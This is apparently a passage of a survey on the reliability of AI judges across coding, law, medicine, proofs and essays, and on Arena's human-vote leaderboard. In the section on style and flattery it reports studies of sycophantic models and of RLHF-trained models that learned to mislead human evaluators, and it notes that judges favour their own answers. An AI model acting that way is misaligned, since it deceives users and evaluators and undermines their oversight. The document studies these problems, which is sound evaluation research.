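Judges are easiest to check on code, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-competition problems, with one correct and one wrong answer in each pair. The answers are solutions to a problem in 2,103 pairs, repairs of a faulty program in 2,409, and test cases in 840, where a test case is an input and the output that a correct program should give. The judge had to pick the correct answer without running any code. It saw each pair in both orders and could not declare a tie, so guessing would score 50%.

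Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 26 judges, averaging 82.1% over the three tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet came second with 79.9%. Models that reason at length before answering scored much higher than those that don't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't, scored 59.1%, while Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 65.6%. Training models specifically to grade helped less. Three fine-tuned judges without long reasoning, two of them with 70 billion parameters, scored only 56% to 57%.

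Jiang and colleagues also sorted the pairs by difficulty, which they defined by how many of the strong judges got a pair right. On the hard pairs, even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 62% to 69%, though this is partly a result of how they defined difficulty.

Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's changed little. In a later version of the benchmark paper, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered the code and found that judges were also sensitive to variable names and misleading comments. Neither affects what a program does, so a judge that followed the program's logic would ignore both. Ordinary comments seem to help slightly. Removing them lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%, and showing judges the generator's whole reply, with its explanations, raised it to 71.4%.

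When judges scored each solution separately from 1 to 5, the two solutions in a pair tied about half the time. The 2025 paper therefore recommends pairwise judging for code, but ties account for much of the difference in accuracy between the two methods. Qwen3-14B scored the correct solution higher in 45.5% of pairs and lower in 7.6%, and tied the rest. If ties were broken at random, the model would be right in 68.9% of pairs, compared with 72.4% in pairwise judging.

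Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 90% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written both solutions, but 73% when Gemini 2.5 Pro had written them itself. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges in software engineering, similarly summarizes earlier studies as showing that judges come close to human preferences on average, but that their verdicts change with the model, the task format and the prompt.

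All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. Today's best models would probably score higher on the same pairs, but the mistakes in code that today's models write are probably also harder to spot.

### Agents that use tools

An agent that uses software tools must choose the right ones, fill in their arguments and call them in a workable order. For *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) covered 15 business domains with 3,808 generated tool-calling workflows, each with a known correct sequence of calls. They wrote three versions of the request for each workflow, each meant to be vaguer than the last, and kept the correct sequence the same. Five generators attempted the requests, and six judges gave each attempt 0, 0.5 or 1 for its choice of tools, its arguments, its ordering and its coverage of the request. A program scored the same four qualities by comparing each attempt with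 the correct sequence.

For each quality, the measure of a judge's performance was

alignment = 1 − |program's score − judge's score|

If the program gives 0.75 and the judge gives 1, the alignment is 0.75. Alignment includes partial credit, so it is not the same as accuracy. A judge that gave full marks to everything would have an alignment equal to the generator's average score, so it could do well without finding any errors.

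Verma and colleagues' main claim is that all six judges converge on an alignment of 77% to 82% when the request is vague and they can't see the correct sequence, a ceiling they say a more capable judge can't exceed. But their full results don't all fall within that range. Alignment was 69% to 73% for the weakest generator, SmolLM3-3B, and 83% to 85% for Llama 3.3 70B. For any one generator, the six judges were within about four points of each other, so alignment depends far more on the generator than on the judge, as it would if the judges gave nearly everything full marks.

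The prompt encouraged this by making 1 the default score. Changing the default to 0.5 raised alignment by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest generators and by at most 1 point for the other three, so the judges were probably doing more than repeating the default with the better generators. They may still have missed most of the errors, and the alignment score can't show whether they did.

Showing judges the correct sequence had mixed effects. It raised QwQ-32B's alignment from 76.6% to 84.1% on the vaguest requests when the generator was Llama 3.1 8B. But it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5, averaged over all conditions. Verma and colleagues think that these two judges anchored on the reference and marked down attempts that reached the same result in a different order.

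To test this, the paper replaced the reference with the correct sequence for an unrelated workflow. On the vaguest requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment was 78.9% with the right reference, 78.9% with the wrong one and 84.6% with none. Gemini seems to have graded more harshly whenever it saw a reference and paid little attention to what the reference contained. The paper calls the result pure anchoring, but a judge that anchored on an unrelated sequence should have marked almost everything as wrong and lost far more than six points.

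The scoring program matched a human annotator on 92.7% of scores for 120 workflows, but on only 82.5% for arguments, where it deducted marks for harmless extras. Extended reasoning made almost no difference, unlike in the coding results. Switching it on or off in QwQ-32B changed alignment by at most 0.3 points.

Judges can also err in opposite directions when they read the full record of an agent's work. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software from the research organisation RAND that alters graded material in known ways and checks whether the verdicts change as they should. One test used edited records of agents responding to harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict on 11 of the 16 records edited to break the grading criteria and 15 of the 16 edited to meet them. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 14 and 12 right, respectively. These results hint that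 Claude tended to miss violations and Gemini tended to see them where there were none, but the samples are small.

### Medicine

Most medical text can't be checked by running a test, so researchers compare judges with clinicians. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Raw agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in 10 studies, and correlations with expert scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13. These ranges cover at most 36 of the 134 studies, and researchers may be less likely to publish results for a judge that failed.

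Judges tended to do better when they had a narrow question and something to check the answer against. They agreed with experts 89% of the time when checking 13,290 separate statements in summaries of hospital stays, but 73% of the time on the quality of mental-health counselling. The highest agreement, 0.96, came from four models jointly scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. An exception is the lowest agreement, 0.66, which came from a task with quite specific labels. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a link between biomedical terms was correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated.

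A judge's measured reliability can depend as much on the human standard as on the task. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The first standard is lenient because matching any one expert counts as agreement, and it becomes easier to meet as the experts disagree more.

A judge can also fail on altered versions of material it handles well. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when checking original medical concepts and 0.24 when checking ones the researchers had changed. Li and colleagues also describe judges that confused long-standing diagnoses with newly inferred ones, which made the models under test look better than they were.

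### Law

Legal questions range from those with an official answer to those on which experienced lawyers disagree. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, covers the easier kind, with official answers. Human raters and a model judge compared GPT-4o's answers with the official ones and reached the same verdict on 88.3% of them. The judge rejected 10.8% that people accepted, often because the answer was correct but incomplete, and accepted only 0.9% that people rejected. These figures give a kappa of about 0.74 between the judge and the human raters, compared with 0.88 between the two human raters.

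Exam essays are harder to grade. In German law exams, students write a full solution to a case, and each step of the reasoning earns marks. In an earlier experiment, 23 people graded 15 beginners' exams on the German scale of 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) cite this experiment in *BenGER* and therefore ask whether a language model judge differs from human graders by more than the human graders differ from each other.

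One study used 45 case solutions: 15 by people working without AI, 15 by people using AI and 15 by models. Three reviewers graded each solution on a ten-part rubric without knowing where it came from. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same rubric and was also given an expert's reference solution. Its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its pass-or-fail decisions had a kappa of 0.60. The judge was off by 10.8 points out of 100 on average, while the three reviewers' scores for a solution typically spanned 23.9 points. By this standard, the judge was about as good as another reviewer.

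The judge did worse on the 15 solutions written by models, where the correlation was 0.64. Nagl and colleagues also took the grade from the person who wrote each case as a reference, and measured the share of the five reviewers whose grades were no closer to it than the judge's. This share was 0.60 for solutions written by people and 0 for those written by models. All six judges they tried showed a similar drop. This is worrying because a benchmark for AI systems consists entirely of model-written answers. But 15 solutions is a small sample, and with five reviewers the share can only change in steps of 0.2.

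Judges did much worse at grading reasoning about human rights. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 assessed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then compared each assessment with the court's own. They rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4's covered each of four steps, such as whether the interference with expression had a legal basis and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

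The judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The judges agreed with each other more, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41. (Alpha corrects for chance, as kappa does, but also works with rating scales and with more than two raters.) The students' alpha was 0.09. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share a rating pattern of their own and can't replace human raters.

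The students' low alpha weakens that conclusion, because an average of three noisy ratings is also noisy. By the standard formula, the reliability of the students' average is 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. Even a perfect judge's expected correlation with that average would be at most about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. This is a rough estimate, because alpha and rank correlation are different statistics, but 0.33 looks much less like a failure beside it. The students' ratings were also within one point of each other 87% of the time. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation for alpha or a correlation to measure. Students and judges agreed about which of three prompts gave the best reasoning, so the judges could compare systems even though their scores for individual answers were unreliable.

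### Mathematical proofs

Human graders in mathematics competitions agree about 90.4% of the time even when they only have to pass or fail a proof, according to a figure cited in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026). Agreement is presumably lower on the usual scale of 0 to 7, where graders must also decide how much a gap in the argument matters.

Much of the disagreement between judges and teachers is about that last decision. *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a model with graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. The assistants agreed with each other on 87% to 95% of marks, depending on the rubric category, while the model's marks matched theirs 63% to 82% of the time. On one late part of a problem, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but the model's marks matched theirs only 33% of the time.

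When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often overlooked an error. The model often found the same errors as the assistants but penalized them more heavily. It also took marks off for missing steps that the course allowed students to skip. A rubric that spelled out these conventions might fix part of the problem, which would be harder to fix if the model couldn't follow the mathematics.

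AI-written proofs may not need a strong judge. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open-weight judges matched frontier models on pass-or-fail agreement at 1% to 10% of the cost. Panels that required every judge to pass a proof were more often right when they passed one, while panels that used a majority vote rejected fewer valid proofs.

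### Rare failures in classroom software

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses judges to look for bad replies in its products. Each of its 21 judges checks for a single fault, such as false claims, excessive praise or answers that do a student's homework. The judges flag replies without blocking them, and analysts then decide whether the product needs to change.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes judges whose flags were mostly false alarms by the time of the study. A second judge failed to confirm 94% of the 140,000 flags raised over six months. A vendor's upgrade to the judge model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the replies had not become less accurate. The team then ran the judges on 2,482 synthetic conversations and found that only 24 of the 4,002 resulting flags (0.6%)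 were correct.

These judges were right most of the time. The 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts on 2,482 conversations, and less than 8% were false alarms. Nearly all the flags were wrong because real failures were so rare. If one reply in 1,000 is bad, a judge that catches every bad reply and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will be 99% accurate overall. But it will raise about ten false alarms for each real failure, so about 91% of its flags will be wrong.

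Rohlfs and colleagues chose a judge model separately for each fault, rewrote many of the rubrics to require clear failures, and for most faults raised a flag only if the same judge failed a reply on every one of several runs. The old rubric for excessive praise, for example, could fail a reply for three phrases of praise close together, even if the praise was specific and came with corrections. After the changes, the judges raised 88 flags on the same conversations, and 43 (48.9%) were correct. They also caught all 570 examples in a separate set of severe failures.

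The measured improvement is large but probably overstated. The team tuned the judges on the same conversations it used to measure them, and it checked the flags by different methods before and after the changes. The severe failures were also designed to be obvious, so catching them all is little evidence that the judges would catch borderline ones. Since the team didn't test the three changes separately, nobody knows which mattered most.

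### Essays, summaries and less common languages

Writing has no correct answer and is usually scored on a scale with several levels. The RAND tests included argumentative essays by school students, which judges scored from 1 to 6. Dev and colleagues changed the formatting, wording or length of ten essays without changing their quality, and checked whether each judge still gave the expected score. Judges were less consistent on the essays than on two sets of yes-or-no safety questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave the expected score to 40% of paraphrased essays.

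Much of this gap comes from how the researchers counted errors. A score of 4 where the expected score is 5 counts as a miss, just as a wrong "yes" does. The four judges were usually close even when they missed. On the essays as a whole, their average error was between 0.23 and 0.48 of a point, and their scores correlated with the expected ones at 0.90 to 0.96. Results for argumentative essays are also weak evidence of how well the judges would grade fiction or poetry, which don't have to argue for a position.

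How well a judge grades summaries depends on whose ratings it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) had rated. Scores from the judge Qwen2.5-32B had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', depending on which quality of the summary was rated. A judge 64 times smaller agreed much less with the experts but about as much with the crowdworkers.

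Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of over 0.6 with the average of the others' ratings, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended on which article the summary was about and hardly at all on which system had written it, while the experts' ratings clearly separated the systems. The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. A researcher with only the crowd's ratings would have concluded that the judge was useless, and a standard reliability check on those ratings would not have revealed the problem.

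Researchers often don't check how reliable judges are in languages with less training text. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists several studies that never compared the judge with people in the language concerned. One of them evaluated answers in Arabic with a method that had been validated only in English.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests judges without human labels by damaging good answers, for example by changing numbers, shuffling sentences or cutting off the end, and checking whether the judge prefers the original. Qwen2.5-7B did so 84% of the time in Hindi, 82% in English, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. When the two answers swapped places, its verdict stayed the same 48% of the time in Swahili and 63% in English. These results come from one small judge and ten original answers per language, so the exact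 differences are uncertain. The paper also reports a 23-point gap between Hindi and Swahili on a combined reliability score, but the scores it gives, 0.714 and 0.550, differ by 16 points.

### Why accuracy varies

The effect of the human standard is the best established. Narayanan kept the judge and the summaries the same and changed only the panel of human raters, and the average correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.04. Expertise may not be the reason, because the experts also rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second. The medical judge similarly fell from 0.83 to 0.51 when only the rule for combining the experts' opinions changed.

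When experts disagree with each other, a judge can't agree with all of them, which lowers its measured agreement. But a judge can still be inaccurate when experts agree. On one problem, the teaching assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, and the model mostly disagreed with them.

Verma and colleagues also isolated the effect of a reference answer by having each judge grade the same attempts with and without one. The reference helped some judges and hurt others, so adding one doesn't reliably improve grading. The other evidence is circumstantial. A judge with official answers did well on questions about statutes, while judges with the court's own reasoning did poorly on human-rights cases. An official answer to a short question nearly determines the grade, but a judge given a court's reasoning must still decide how thorough another argument is.

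*CodeJudgeBench* used executable tests to produce its labels but didn't show the judges the results. The tests therefore made the measurement of the judges' accuracy trustworthy without improving that accuracy.

Judges may do better on problems they can solve. Reasoning models are better at both writing and judging code, and GPT-4 made its error in the bookstore sum while judging two wrong answers, but neither finding isolates the effect. A direct test would have each judge attempt every problem and compare the accuracy of its verdicts on the problems it solved and on the rest. Jiang and colleagues had most judges write their own solution before choosing, but they don't report that comparison. The proof-grading results suggest that this explanation is incomplete, because the model often found the errors but still gave different marks from the teachers.

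The remaining explanations are hard to separate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code with 90% accuracy and its own with 73%. The benchmark only includes problems for which the generator produced both correct and incorrect solutions, so when Gemini judged its own code, it was judging problems it could not reliably solve. Those problems were probably harder than the ones Claude sometimes failed, the wrong solutions probably looked more like the right ones, and Gemini was the stronger generator. Any of these differences could have lowered its accuracy.

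Other evidence supports the idea that similar answers are harder to tell apart. GPT-4 agreed with people less often when the two models being compared were closely matched. Judges that scored almost perfectly on older sets of coding pairs did worse on *CodeJudgeBench*, which attributes the drop to the subtler errors of newer generators. This explanation is still conjecture, because the problems changed along with the answers.

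The evidence that judges struggle to grade generators stronger than themselves is weaker. In the German law results, the judges did worse on solutions written by models. But the drop appeared even with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge, although some of the solutions came from much weaker models. The cause may therefore be something else about model-written answers, such as fluent prose that makes a missing step harder to notice.

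### Results by task

Most of the figures in the table below can't be compared because they use different metrics. A judge that is consistently ten points too harsh can correlate perfectly with human scores and still fail many answers that people would pass. Alignment gives partial credit, and raw agreement isn't corrected for chance. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how rare failures are. Even the two pairwise accuracy figures, for code and for languages, come from different judges on pairs of very different difficulty.

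| Task | Standard | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the correct code or test case | Executed tests and known outputs | 82% accuracy for the best of 26 judges | Jiang and colleagues |
| Grading tool use on vague requests, with no reference | Program that knows the correct sequence | 69% to 85% alignment, with partial credit | Verma and colleagues |
| Medical text of many kinds | Experts, in 13 studies | 0.66 to 0.96 raw agreement | Li and colleagues |
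| Short answers about statutes | Human raters with official answers | 88% raw agreement | *Beyond Case Law* |
| German law case solutions | Average of three blind reviewers | Correlation 0.76; kappa 0.60 for pass or fail | Nagl and colleagues |
| Reasoning about human-rights cases | Average of three law students | Correlation 0.16 to 0.33 | Raina and colleagues |
| Students' proofs | Teaching assistants | 63% to 82% raw agreement | *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* |
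| Rare faults in classroom software | Review of the flags | 0.6% of flags correct before redesign, 48.9% after | Rohlfs and colleagues |
| School essays scored 1 to 6 | Expected scores | Correlation 0.90 to 0.96 | Dev and colleagues |
| News summaries | Three experts | Correlation 0.43 to 0.61 | Narayanan |
| The same news summaries | Five crowdworkers | Correlation 0.03 to 0.07 | Narayanan |
| Preferring an original answer to a damaged copy | Known from how the pair was made | 84% accuracy in Hindi, 66% in Swahili | KC |

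## Why preference leaderboards still use human votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by how often people prefer their answers. Zheng and colleagues compared its votes with GPT-4's verdicts in 2023. Language models could judge the answers much faster than people, for a few cents per verdict. The site uses an automated scorer for new models, but replaces those scores once enough people have voted.

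### From one vote to a ranking

A visitor to Arena's Battle Mode enters a request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can send follow-up messages to the same two models before voting for one, for a tie, or for neither. As Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains, the site then reveals both names and draws new models for the next response. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count toward the rankings only if the voter didn't know which models had answered.

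The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each AI model i has a strength p_i, which is a positive number, and its chance of beating model j is

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins two thirds of its votes against C. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, so A should be three times as strong as C and beat it 75% of the time. This lets the site rank two models that voters have never compared directly. Real votes are never this consistent, so the software looks for the strengths that make the whole set of votes most probable.

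Arena shows these strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A model's rating R is 400 × log₁₀(p) plus a constant, so the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning a vote, and a 10-point lead means only 51.4%. If two models 10 points apart were compared only with each other, it would take nearly 5,000 votes, not counting ties, to show at the usual 95% confidence level that one was ahead. Arena therefore publishes a confidence interval with each rating and treats models as tied when their intervals overlap.

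### Scale and ownership

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site now called Arena in April 2023. It moved to its own domain as LMArena in 2024 and became an independent company in April 2025, according to *Arena (AI platform)*, an encyclopedia article. It took its current name in January 2026, when it had more than 5 million monthly users. By June it had over 10 million monthly users and had collected 82 million votes. It has separate leaderboards for text, web development, search, documents, images, video and agents, and added one for 3D models in November 2026.

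Arena belongs to its founders and investors. It raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Constantin (2026) put its annualized revenue at $100 million. Voting is free, and Arena earns its money by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, so some of its customers are companies whose models it ranks. This makes outside checks more valuable, though it doesn't show that the rankings are biased. Arena has published its ranking code and some of its voting data.

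### What people supply

A preference leaderboard measures what people prefer. If 70% of users choose a short answer and every judge chooses the long one, the judges have predicted the preference incorrectly, however good their reasons. On a coding benchmark, by contrast, running a test can show that a judge is right and most users are wrong. A judge may become very good at predicting preferences, but checking this still requires new human votes, because people's expectations change as models improve.

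The people who vote also write the questions. A fixed set of questions goes out of date and can leak into models' training data, while visitors bring new problems every day. A language model could also write new questions, but they would be predictions of what people ask.

A request often leaves out the information that decides which answer is better. Suppose a tenant asks for an email to a landlord about broken heating and gets two drafts, one friendly and one that cites the law. The tenant knows whether this is the first complaint or the fifth, but a model judge has only the request and the drafts. No rubric written in advance could cover such details for millions of users.

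Arena makes a related argument for unpaid voters. It says they judge answers to their own prompts out of interest, and that some are specialists a labelling firm couldn't hire. This is plausible, but unpaid voters also have no obligation to read both answers carefully.

Another problem with using a model as the judge is that the strongest judges are also among the models being ranked. In September 2026 Arena reported that model judges chose their own responses 70% more often than people did. At that rate, if people preferred a model's answers in 30% of comparisons, the model would prefer them in 51%. Comparing judges with human voters accounts for differences in quality but not in taste, because a judge that likes detailed answers and also writes them will often choose its own.

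### Predicting a ranking and predicting a vote

LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, tried early on to reproduce the site's rankings without new votes. To build a benchmark called Arena-Hard, it started with 200,000 user queries and used software to group them into more than 4,000 topics. A language model then helped select varied and demanding prompts from these topics for the final set of 500. GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's answers against those of an older GPT-4.

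Across 20 leading models of the time, Arena-Hard's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the arena's, and MT-Bench's had a correlation of 0.91. A stricter measure gave credit only when a benchmark separated two models with 95% confidence and put them in the same order as the arena. On that measure, Arena-Hard scored 89% and MT-Bench 26%. A benchmark can therefore have a high rank correlation and still fail to separate most of the models, because the correlation depends mainly on telling strong models from weak ones.

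Predicting single votes is much harder. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a researcher asks a question about scientific literature, two models write answers that cite papers, and the researcher votes for one. The project collected over 13,000 votes and used some of them to test judges. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, picked the researcher's choice 65.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers were fairly consistent with each other, so random voting doesn't explain all of o3's disagreements with them. o3 is now old, and today's judges may well do better.

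A judge can be mediocre at predicting individual votes and still rank models correctly. Suppose people prefer model A to model B 55% of the time, and a judge predicts each vote with 70% accuracy, whichever model the person preferred. The judge will choose A in 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52% of comparisons. This is a smaller lead than A has among people, but with enough comparisons the judge will still rank A above B.

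This works only if the judge's errors don't favour one of the models. Dorner and colleagues showed that a biased judge can reverse a ranking. Here, if a slight preference for B's style changed 3% of all verdicts from A to B, A's share would fall to 49%, putting B ahead, while the judge's accuracy on single votes would drop only to about 69%.

Arena's own system for predicting votes, AutoEval, appeared in July 2026. It uses a reward model that Arena trained on millions of votes. To rate a new model, AutoEval has the model answer real prompts, then scores its answers and those of other models. It converts each pair of scores into a fractional vote, so scores of 2 and 1 would give the first answer 0.73 of a vote. It then combines these fractional votes with the human votes on other models and calculates a rating in the usual way. This takes less than an hour, while collecting human votes takes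 days.

Arena trained one version of AutoEval on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later, which are the ones that would need a prediction. The predicted ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. In pairwise comparisons of more than 40 models, AutoEval identified the better model over 90% of the time when the gap was larger than 10 points, and every time when it was larger than 15. These results are impressive because a 15-point lead corresponds to winning only 52% of votes.

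The same reward model predicted single votes 8% to 10% more accurately than prompted judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, though Arena doesn't report the accuracy itself. Arena attributes the difference to close cases, in which neither answer is better in every respect and a general-purpose judge has little basis for guessing what people will like. Newer judges might narrow the gap, but the reward model has an advantage because it learned from the voters whose choices it predicts.

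Kargi and Salinas (2026) add a margin of error to judged ratings to account for their remaining gap from human ratings. Their method, split conformal prediction, calculates the margin from the gaps for models that have both ratings. With 19 such models and a target of 90%, for example, the margin would be the 18th smallest gap. If that gap were 25 points, a new model with a judged rating of 1,450 would get a range from 1,425 to 1,475. On average, such ranges contain the human rating at least 90% of the time, provided the new model resembles the earlier ones. A model with an unusual style might not resemble them, and judges are also most likely to differ from people on such models.

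### Style, flattery and mistakes that voters miss

Even a perfect prediction of the votes would repeat whatever is wrong with them. Voters tend to favour long answers with headings, lists and bold text. Arena's correction for this, called style control, adds these features to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that i beats j = (ln 10 / 400) × (R_i − R_j) + Σ γ_k z_k

Each z_k is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and γ_k is the effect of that feature on the vote. The software estimates the effects and the ratings together. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.41 and an Elo lead of 70 points. If A's answers are always longer, and a difference of that size adds 0.30 to the log-odds across the site, A's corrected lead is 0.11 in log-odds, or about 18 Elo points.

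The correction can change the order of models. When Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) applied it to the arena in *Does Style Matter?*, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. But style control doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so an answer that is longer because it covers a case the other one missed still loses part of the credit. The corrected ranking shows how models would compare if their answers had similar length and formatting, assuming these features have the same effect everywhere.

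Flattery is harder to measure than length. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with their mistaken belief to a correct one. Reward models trained on human preferences did the same, so replacing voters with a model trained on their preferences doesn't help. LMArena has worked on a sentiment correction, similar to style control, to separate the effects of tone and emotional appeal from helpfulness. A correction for cheerful wording would still miss an answer that flatters the user by agreeing with them in a neutral tone.

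Voters also reward answers that they can't check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human feedback and then had people with limited time assess their answers. After the models were trained, people were more likely to accept their wrong answers, by 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming problems, although the models hadn't become better at the tasks. Arena's visitors often ask about things they don't know, so they could probably make the same mistake. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference.

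### The dispute over private testing

Developers can test unreleased models on the site under codenames. Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, first appeared there as "Nano Banana". By April 2025 the site had run more than 300 such tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), written partly by employees of the AI developer Cohere, argued that this system favoured a few large companies.

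Singh and colleagues made three main allegations. A few companies could test many private variants and publish only the best score, and Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The site also showed proprietary models to voters more often and removed fewer of them, which gave their developers more data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received about 30%. Finally, Singh and colleagues argued that this data helps developers improve their scores. In their experiment, training on arena data raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%.

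Arena replied that its rules for private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer, as far as the site's capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But an equal right to submit variants most benefits companies that can afford to build dozens. Arena also confirmed that it publishes results only for models that become publicly available, so the scores of rejected variants stay private.

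A company's gain from publishing its best score depends on how the variants differ. If they are all equally good, the gain comes only from luck. Arena estimated this effect at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, and said it disappears as new votes arrive. A rough calculation supports the estimate. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, and the highest of 50 equally good variants will score on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. Arena was therefore right to object to a simulated gain of 100 points, which depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. Still, 11 points can change the order of close competitors until the new votes come in.

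If the variants really differ, new votes won't remove the gain. Arena considers this a benefit, because testing helps a developer find its best model. Users benefit only if the variant that wins votes is also more useful and is the one they get. Neither was clear with Llama 4 Maverick. The version Meta entered in the arena, which it described as optimized for conversation, placed second in April 2025. The public could download a different version, which placed 32nd when tested separately. Arena changed its policies afterwards.

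Arena said that it samples the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give visitors a better experience. It put the share of open models at 40.9% and said that the paper's figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama. The two figures use different definitions of "open", and neither shows whether the sampling was fair. Unequal sampling can also affect the ratings. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) compared several ranking methods and found that Bradley-Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. A new model with few comparisons could look stronger than it was. They preferred Glicko, a method used in e-sports. Arena's confidence intervals reduce this risk only for readers who look at more than the rank.

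Arena objected that the 112% figure came from Arena-Hard, where a model acts as judge, and not from human votes. That is correct, but later evidence from Arena supports the broader point that a developer with access to votes can use them to climb the ranking. In October 2026, Arena reported training image generators on 5 million of its votes, combined with rubric-based rewards. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live image leaderboard, where people vote. The result doesn't show how much the votes contributed, and the images may simply have become better.

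After the dispute, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. The provisional label deals with lucky scores, but developers who can try more variants still have an advantage.

### Dividing the work between judges and people

AutoEval's reward model supplies a score on the first day, labeled to show its origin, and human votes then confirm or correct it. A developer with 30 candidate models could also use the reward model to choose five for a full test with people. This is sensible because a mistake among the weaker candidates matters little, and people still decide between the finalists.

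Another approach is to let judges handle clear cases and send the disputed ones to people. If a panel of judges compares 10,000 pairs of answers and is unanimous on 8,000, people need to read only the other 2,000. But at the 90.9% accuracy of Kohli's unanimous panels, more than 700 of the 8,000 unanimous verdicts would be wrong without anyone noticing. People should also label a random sample of the unanimous cases and use it to correct the overall score.

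Specialist questions need people who can check the answers, as in *SciArena*. They often need more than one expert, since doctors disagree among themselves, as do lawyers. Language-model judges can reduce the experts' work by checking anything with a definite answer, such as whether a cited paper exists, and leaving the experts to decide whether the paper supports the argument.

Agents make it harder to ask for votes at all. *Computer Agent Arena* has people compare two agents that operate a computer, but reading two long records of work takes far more effort than reading two answers. Arena's leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, uses what happens during ordinary work instead. The site randomly assigns a model to each session and records five signals, as Arena describes:

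- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user praises the work more often than complaining about it
- whether the agent's response to a correction satisfies the user
- how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command
- whether it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist

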